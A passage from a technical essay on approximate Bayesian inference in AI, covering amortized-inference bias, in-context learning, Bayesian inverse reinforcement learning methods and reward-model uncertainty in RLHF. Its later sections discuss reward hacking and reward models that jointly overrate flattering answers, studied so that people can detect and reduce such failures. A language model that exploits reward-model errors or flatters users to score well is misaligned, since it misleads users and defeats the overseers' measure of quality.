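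Under A, the inference network has to describe the contents while the box is closed, and the best it can do is 50%. After a look that shows a ball, the exact posterior is 90%. The gap is

½ log(0.5 / 0.9) + ½ log(0.5 / 0.1) = 0.51 nats

Under B, the network can match the exact posterior by waiting for the observation, so there is no gap. Each box multiplies the odds in favour of B by 1.67, and ten boxes multiply them by about 165. The learner comes to favour the hypothesis that hidden objects have no settled state, although no observation supports it. It would then have little reason to use earlier clues about what is in a box.

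Giving the inference network later observations during training would remove this gap, as would an early observation that reveals the contents. A better memory would not, because the missing information has yet to be observed.

This result comes from a calculation on a toy problem, not from a trained world model. Experiments on related models make a similar effect plausible. Variational fits of the earnings data underestimated how long changes last, and image models left many of their hidden units unused. But large world models have far more flexible inference networks than those earnings models, and their designers often change the training objective, so the size and even the direction of the bias could differ.

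### Whether in-context learning is Bayesian

A language model can learn from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. If the training text came from many sources, the best prediction of the next word implicitly weighs those sources by their posterior probabilities. Training rewards good predictions, so a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, may learn to approximate this weighting.

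Researchers can test the idea when they generate the training data themselves and know the exact answer. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) trained a transformer on 12.8 million prompts from a mixture of known families of problems, and the transformer closely matched the behaviour of the exact Bayesian mixture. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) describes experiments by Reuter and colleagues, who trained transformers to output posteriors over hidden quantities. These posteriors often matched those from high-quality MCMC on simulated and real data, and sometimes beat those from older approximate methods.

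*Learning Source Structure* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which transformers tracked the Bayesian answer on the families of problems they had trained on but departed from it on others. One would expect this of amortized inference, which is usually least accurate on data that were rare in training.

Transformers also favor simple hypotheses. In *In-Context Occam's Razor*, Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) tested them on sequences and linear regression data that both a simple and a more complex type of process could explain. When the simple process had generated the data, the transformers consistently favored it. GPT-4 showed a similar preference on logical functions.

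Exact inference also produces such a preference, as in the coin example, so the preference is not evidence of unequal approximation error. Detecting the error requires comparing the strength of the preference with its strength under exact inference.

Accurate predictions can also make wrong beliefs hard to detect. Suppose hypotheses A and B are equally probable, and the next word is "yes" with probability 50% under A and 52% under B. An exact learner predicts "yes" with probability 51%. A network that assigns A a probability of only 1% predicts "yes" with probability 51.98%, which raises its expected loss by about 0.0002 nats, too little for training to correct easily. If A also implies a 50% chance of a later accident and B implies none, the network estimates that risk at 0.5% when it should be 25%.

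For ordinary language models, nobody knows the exact posterior over everything that could have produced a text. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) argues that earlier work therefore could not distinguish Bayesian computation from learned rules of thumb. One solution is to give the model an explicit problem and ask for its probabilities.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) first checks whether a model's probabilities are consistent. If a model gives 60% to one outcome and 50% to the only alternative, somebody can sell it a bet on each, with a payout of 1 for the winning bet. The model would pay 1.10 in total and get back exactly 1, whichever outcome occurs. The paper then introduces ProteinWorld, an invented world in which the model identifies a protein from experiments. The invented names and random parameters prevent the model from relying on memory,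 and a program computes the reference posterior.

The error was measured as KL(p ‖ q), where p is the reference posterior and q is the model's, because this measure heavily penalises a model for discarding a plausible hypothesis. The calculation raises any probability below one in a million to that value. If the model gives zero probability to a hypothesis whose reference probability is 20%, that hypothesis alone adds about 2.4 nats to the error.

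Language models generally violated Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning first. Modern reasoning models computed exact posteriors when a formula existed and stayed consistent over more than ten observations. When they could run code, they also closely approximated posteriors that have no formula.

This is good evidence that current systems can do Bayesian inference when the problem states the hypotheses and the prior, but weaker evidence about the beliefs a model brings to a question that nobody has formalised. Running code also reintroduces the errors of whatever inference method the model chooses. If it writes a variational program, for example, the odds it computes can depend on whether it uses the centred or the non-centred form.

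### Inductive bias or approximation error

A network can fit its training data in many different ways. Its tendency to reach some solutions rather than others is its inductive bias, which depends on its architecture, its initial weights and the way gradient descent changes them. Many researchers would describe this tendency as inductive bias, not as failed inference. Without a stated prior, there is no exact posterior for the network's solution to differ from.

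Gradient descent's choice among solutions that fit the data can be equivalent to a prior. In a simple case, a model predicts an output by adding two weighted features. Its one training example has both features equal to 1 and an output of 2, so any two weights that add up to 2 fit perfectly. Gradient descent from zero changes both weights equally and stops at 1 and 1, which is exactly the posterior mean if each weight has a standard normal prior and there is no noise.

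A single run still leaves out the posterior uncertainty, which is a standard deviation of 0.71 for each weight. But if many runs start from random draws from the prior, their final weights are exact draws from the posterior, so the critics' claim about ensembles is true in this linear case. Extending it to large networks is a conjecture, because their training doesn't have such a simple solution.

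Now suppose we record the second feature in different units, so that it equals 10. Gradient descent from zero then attributes 1.98 of the output to the second feature and only 0.02 to the first. We can call this a different prior or an error caused by the choice of units, depending on whether the learner was supposed to have a particular prior. For the Scientist AI Predictor, P_n is the declared target, so a departure from it is an approximation error whatever its cause. For an ordinary language model, the same preference for solutions that are easy to reach may count only as inductive bias.

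Some behaviour is difficult to attribute to a prior. If a learner believes that observations are independent given the hypothesis, their order should not affect its conclusions, whatever its prior over those hypotheses. Filbry and colleagues cite studies in which language models gave different answers when the order changed, and weighted evidence by its position in the prompt. A prior under which order carries information could produce this behaviour, and order often does carry information in ordinary text, so researchers can test for the bias most clearly by telling the model that the order is random.

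A network that neglects an explanation of harm because gradient descent rarely finds it is as dangerous to someone who relies on its answers as one that neglects it because of a loose bound, but the remedy depends on the cause. More computation can reduce an approximation error, whereas if the neglect comes from the prior, the system needs a different prior or more data.

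## Consequences for what AI systems infer about human values

An AI system that serves a person's interests has to infer those interests, and the person's behaviour is one source of evidence. In reinforcement learning, a program receives a reward function, which scores each situation, and searches for behaviour that earns a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with observed behaviour and searches for the reward function that would explain it. The Bayesian version gives every candidate reward function a probability, so, like the Scientist AI Predictor, it has an exact posterior to approximate. Because some candidates are much harder to evaluate than others, the approximation error can differ between them.

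### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) introduced the method of that name, which starts with a prior over reward functions. A bell curve centred on zero suits the reward of each situation if most situations probably don't matter to the person. If the person is probably heading for a few goals, the paper suggests a prior with peaks at high and low rewards.

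The method also needs a model of how the person acts. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward the person can expect after taking action a in situation s and acting as well as possible from then on, with later rewards counting for less. A noisily rational person chooses a with probability

p(a | s, R) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

where the sum runs over all the available actions. The coefficient β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If two options differ in value by 1, the person picks the better one 73% of the time when β is 1 and 95% of the time when β is 3.

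Behaviour usually fits several reward functions. If somebody keeps taking an action that leads at random to one of three places, they may want to reach any of the three. Ramachandran and Amir therefore keep the whole posterior distribution over reward functions. They prove that an assistant facing the same situations minimises its expected loss by acting as if the posterior mean of the reward were the true reward. If approximate inference gets the relative probabilities of two goals wrong, it shifts that mean and therefore changes the assistant's behaviour.

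Computing Q takes the most work because Q depends on everything the person could do afterwards, so the learner has to solve a separate planning problem for each candidate reward function. Chan and van der Schaar (2021) note in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that solving one such problem with a neural network can take hours, and that a sampler would have to do it thousands of times. A practical learner therefore has to limit the computation it uses for planning.

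### How a short planning horizon changes the odds

Suppose a person walks to work instead of driving on 20 mornings in a row. One hypothesis is that the person cares about long-term health, and each walk brings a small benefit on every later day, discounted by 2% per day of delay. The other is that the person just enjoys the walk. With exact planning, each walk has a probability of 0.8 under the health goal and 0.7 under the enjoyment goal. With equal priors, the odds after 20 walks are (0.8/0.7)²⁰, or about 14 to 1 for health.

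Now suppose the learner's planner looks only 17 days ahead. It counts 29% of the health benefit, so the probability of each walk under the health goal falls to 0.6. The enjoyment comes on the same morning, so the probability under the enjoyment goal stays at 0.7. The odds become (0.7/0.6)²⁰, or about 22 to 1, in favor of enjoyment.

| Days the planner looks ahead | Probability of each walk under the health goal | Odds after 20 walks |
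|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.60 | 22 to 1 for enjoyment |
| 47 | 0.70 | even |
| 150 | 0.79 | 11 to 1 for health |
| No limit | 0.80 | 14 to 1 for health |

The 17-day planner shifts the log odds by 5.75 nats. The error lies in the likelihood, so even perfect sampling from the resulting posterior would reproduce it. With two options a day, the number of possible sequences of choices grows from about 131,000 over 17 days to about 140 trillion over 47. Good planners don't check every sequence, but they still tend to need more computation, or cruder shortcuts, to account for distant consequences.

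More observations make the inference worse, because each choice adds its own error. Someone with the health goal would drive about one morning in five. After 160 walks in 200 mornings, exact planning gives odds of about 170 to 1 in favor of the health goal, while the 17-day planner gives odds of about 500,000 to 1 in favor of enjoyment.

The error can also favour long-term goals. A planner that estimates distant benefits with a learned formula may overestimate them, and the learner would then infer that people have more foresight, or more concern for the future, than they do.

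### Four ways to handle the planning

Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, PolicyWalk, is a Markov chain over reward functions. To save computation, it stores the best plan for the current reward function and revises it only when a proposed change to the reward function makes another plan better. It still plans exactly, so it avoids the error in the walking example, but only in small worlds.

Chan and van der Schaar's method, AVRIL, avoids repeated planning altogether. One neural network outputs a mean and a variance for each reward, which together form q. Another outputs a single set of Q-values. Training maximises

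log p(choices | Q) − KL(q ‖ prior) + λ log q(reward implied by Q)

A true lower bound on the log evidence would average the first term over reward functions drawn from q, each with its own Q-values. AVRIL uses one set of Q-values for all of them, and the last term only pushes q toward consistency with those values. Chan and van der Schaar call learning the two together "theoretically suspect", because no single set of Q-values can reflect a distribution of rewards.

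This can make the error bars misleading. For any fixed set of Q-values, only the last two terms affect q. If a reward's prior is a standard bell curve and the Q-values imply a reward of zero, the best variance for q is 1 − λ, which is 0.9 when λ is 0.1 and 0.1 when λ is 0.9. The user sets λ, so the width of q depends on that setting rather than the evidence, however many choices the learner has seen.

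Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to keep the full posterior without repeated planning. Going from rewards to Q-values requires a plan, but going back takes one step:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × (average value of the best action in the next situation)

where γ is the discount factor. Their method, ValueWalk, is a Markov chain over Q-values. At each step it computes the implied rewards, evaluates the prior on those, and evaluates the likelihood on the Q-values.

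Tests comparing ValueWalk and PolicyWalk used gridworlds, small grids of squares that an agent moves around. On a three-by-three grid, the rewards the two methods produced did not differ significantly in distribution. On a grid of 144 squares, PolicyWalk took 246 seconds for each effectively independent sample, while ValueWalk took 0.77 seconds.

In the small grid, AVRIL's narrow q also gave extremely low probability to the true rewards of −30 for one square and +10 for the exit. The exact posterior captured a dependence between the rewards, which a q that treats them as independent cannot represent. An agent may head for the exit because the exit is good or because every other square is bad, so the exit's reward could be negative only if the others were negative too.

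ValueWalk remains slow on larger problems. On three standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, it took 2 to 19 hours, whereas AVRIL took 1 to 5 minutes. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) therefore returns to variational inference, but puts the distribution over the Q-values and lets it include correlations. The method, QVIRL, then uses the same one-step formula to derive a distribution over rewards.

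QVIRL also relies on approximations, because the value of the best action is the maximum of several uncertain numbers and does not follow a bell curve. A simple shortcut uses only the action with the highest mean. If two actions have independent values, each with mean 0 and variance 1, the better of them averages 0.56, but the shortcut gives 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, this makes the reward one step earlier look 0.51 too high. By default, QVIRL approximates the maximum with a bell curve of matching mean and variance. The mean and variance are exact for two actions but only approximate for more, so the error can still vary with the number of uncertain options in a situation.

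### Calibration against known rewards

Bajgar and colleagues tested QVIRL on 100 random eight-by-eight gridworlds. They drew the rewards from a Gaussian distribution, simulated a noisily rational expert, and gave each method five demonstrations of five steps each. As a reference, they used 5,000 posterior samples from ValueWalk. They checked each method's coverage against the known rewards. The last column of the table shows the score of an agent that acts on each method's average reward, where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is the best possible.

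| Method | True rewards inside 90% intervals | Expert's action probabilities inside 90% intervals | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 88.8% | 91.0% | 75 |
| QVIRL | 90.1% | 91.3% | 71 |
| AVRIL | 52.1% | 72.7% | −22 |

AVRIL was badly overconfident, even though Bajgar and colleagues had picked the λ that brought it closest to the reference on ten other gridworlds. They attribute the failure to AVRIL's single set of Q-values, which commits it to one plan, so the reward posterior omits the uncertainty about which plan is best. AVRIL's average reward estimates were also too close to the prior. They report that q returned to the prior when λ was too low and collapsed toward a single value when λ was too high, which fits the calculation above.

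Overconfidence also affected how the learner chose new demonstrations. In another test, each method chose the starting squares for up to 30 demonstrations, one at a time, to learn as much as possible about the rewards. QVIRL did nearly as well as ValueWalk, but AVRIL stopped improving after its first 10 choices.

QVIRL's good coverage doesn't mean that it matched the exact posterior. Its predictions of the expert's actions differed from ValueWalk's by an average total variation distance of 0.21, not far below AVRIL's 0.25. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any set of actions. The agents also performed differently when the rewards turned out badly, which is when a safety-minded user would care most. When each was designed to be cautious, QVIRL's agent averaged 50 in the worst tenth of cases under the reference posterior, and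 ValueWalk's averaged 62.

The test also checked each reward separately. A learner can have calibrated intervals for every square and still assign the wrong odds to two whole goals, as in the walking example. Researchers could test those odds with simulation-based calibration, treating the goals as the hypotheses.

The evidence is more limited outside gridworlds. QVIRL learned to play two Atari games from raw images, and did well at landing a simulated spacecraft and driving on a simulated highway. No reference posterior exists for those tasks, so the experiments measured QVIRL's performance and how well it predicted actions. The Atari demonstrator was another program, which chose its actions using the same noisily rational formula that QVIRL assumes.

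Chan and van der Schaar tested their method, AVRIL, on doctors' decisions in the records of intensive-care patients. AVRIL predicted when doctors would use ventilators and antibiotics at least as accurately as rival methods. But its overconfidence on gridworlds shows that accurate predictions are weak evidence that the inferred rewards are correct. Those rewards can't be checked directly, because nobody knows the doctors' true reward function.

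### Uncertainty in reward models

Developers of language models usually learn what people want from comparisons. A rater sees two answers and picks one, and a network called a reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. Under the usual assumption, a one-point difference in score means a rater picks the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that score well. Each score applies to a complete answer, so the developer doesn't have to solve a planning problem for each candidate reward function.

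Most reward models output a single score, with no posterior. *RewardUQ* (2026) surveys methods that add a posterior. The most common is an ensemble, in which several reward models score each answer and the spread of their scores serves as the uncertainty estimate. To save computation, the models often share one large pretrained network and differ only in a small final part.

Others use a Laplace approximation, again only for a small part of the network, because the table of curvatures would otherwise be too large to store. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) applies it to a final part with about 512 parameters and leaves the language model beneath it fixed. The posterior then includes no uncertainty about what the fixed part computes. If raters respond to a quality that the fixed part doesn't represent, no setting of the 512 parameters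 can express that hypothesis, so the posterior gives it no weight.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) treats both the final weights and the hidden features of each answer as uncertain. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) uses variational inference to estimate a posterior over the reward from a few example comparisons. *RewardUQ* compares common ensemble and Laplace methods and finds that a model's size and starting weights matter most.

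The uncertainty is useful because it lets the developer penalise answers that the reward model can't judge reliably. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive such a penalty. If the posterior for an answer's reward is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the cautious score is

μ − σ² / (2c)

where c is the weight of a separate penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point. Suppose c is 1, answer A has mean 3 and standard deviation 2, and answer B has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5. The cautious scores are 1 and 1.88, so B wins. If the approximation halves the standard deviation for A, its score rises to 2.5 and A wins. Hahami and colleagues accordingly warn that the penalty is only as informative as the posterior behind it. With five ensemble members, chance alone gives the estimated variance a typical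 error of about 71%.

### Errors that every member shares

An ensemble can expose an error only if its members disagree. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the members share. Suppose five reward models all rate flattering answers 2 points too high. They would give the same scores, and disagree in the same places, if they had no such error and flattering answers really were 2 points better. The developer therefore cannot distinguish the two cases by any calculation on the scores.

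An exact posterior might represent uncertainty about flattering answers better than the five-model ensemble does. It would keep some probability on the explanation that raters enjoy flattery without benefiting from it, so its predictions for those answers would be widely spread. If all five models miss that explanation, their predictions will be similar and the ensemble will understate the uncertainty.

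Adding members helps little when their errors are correlated. If each of J models has error variance σ² and the average correlation between errors is ρ, the average score has error variance

σ² × ( 1/J + ρ (J − 1)/J )

With a correlation of 0.5, five models reduce the variance to 0.6σ², and adding more can't reduce it below 0.5σ². In one of Afrin and Shihab's experiments, panels of four reward models had the effect of about 1.5 independent ones.

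Searching for high-scoring answers makes the remaining error worse. Under certain assumptions about the errors, the highest-scoring of K candidate answers has an expected error of at most √(2v log K), where v is the error variance of the average score. For 32 candidates and models whose errors each have a standard deviation of 1 point, the limit is 2.63 points with one model. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the limit falls to 2.04 with five models and 1.86 with infinitely many.

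In experiments, ensembles of reward models have helped, but only to a limited extent. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles reduced reward hacking, in which a language model earns high scores by exploiting the reward model's errors. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately worked better than those whose members differed only in the final training. Some forms of reward hacking remained because all the members made similar mistakes. Afrin and Shihab used five reward models to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Using five models instead of one led to a correct choice about 3 percentage points more often, and the scores overstated the quality of the chosen answers less. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly beat a plain average at choosing correct answers.

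Detecting a shared error takes evidence from outside the ensemble, such as an exact answer key. If the evidence comes from an imperfect outside judge, the judge's own mistakes look just like an error shared by all the models. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside judges solve this problem if their mistakes are independent of each other and of the models' errors. Their two judges agreed moderately on mathematics problems (rank correlation 0.42) but tended to disagree on open-ended questions (−0.21). Developers most need outside evidence on questions about values, but these are mostly open-ended, so the evidence is weakest there.

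These studies measure how well reward models predict preferences or select answers. They don't compare a deployed model's beliefs with an exact posterior over what people want, which would require a prior that nobody has specified for most deployed reward models. We therefore don't know how much unequal approximation error distorts what these models infer about human values.

### Biases that more computation does not cure

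A learner with unlimited computation could still get a person's values wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. They point out that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. For example, someone who plays chess well may be trying to win, or may be trying to lose and choosing the worst moves for that purpose.

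The two explanations of the chess player predict the same moves, so no amount of evidence can separate them. Preferring simpler explanations does little to help, because reversing both the goal and the planner takes only a few extra symbols in a program, which makes the two about equally simple. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that some absurd explanations are among the simplest, such as that the person gets a reward for doing whatever they do.

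They argue, but do not prove, that any explanation people would accept is considerably more complicated, because it has to specify the size of every human bias. They conclude that the learner needs assumptions about what counts as reasonable behaviour, which it cannot get from observation alone. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning makes such an assumption by fixing the planner as noisily rational.

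The noisily rational model can cause a different kind of error because it treats mistakes as random, while people make many of the same mistakes over and over. Under this model, a smoker who wants to quit and keeps failing looks like somebody who wants to smoke.

The walking example shows how a wrong model of the person differs from a calculation error. Suppose the person cares about health but looks only 17 days ahead, and so walks on 12 mornings out of 20. A learner that plans exactly but assumes the person has perfect foresight gets odds of 5 to 1 for enjoyment. A learner that plans only 17 days ahead, which was a source of error before, now models the person accurately and gets odds of 1.6 to 1 for health. After 200 mornings with the same share of walks, the exact planner's odds for enjoyment, the wrong goal, are more than 10 million to 1.

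| Problem | Effect of more computation | Effect of more behaviour of the same kind | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal approximation error | Reduces it | Can increase confidence in the wrong goal | Better planning or inference |
| Values that behaviour cannot identify | None | None | Assumptions about what people want and how they reason |
| Wrong model of human error | None | Can increase confidence in the wrong goal | A better model of the person |

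These problems can combine. The absurd explanation that the person is rewarded for whatever they do requires no planning, so even the crudest planner evaluates it exactly. Suppose a learner gives the health goal prior odds of 100 to 1 over a version of this explanation that also gives each walk a probability of 0.8. With exact planning, the odds stay at 100 to 1. With the 17-day planner, they fall by a factor of about 315 after 20 walks, and the absurd explanation leads by about 3 to 1. The opposite explanation, that the person dislikes health and plans perversely, needs the same planning as the health goal. If the planner makes the same error for both, the odds between them don't change.
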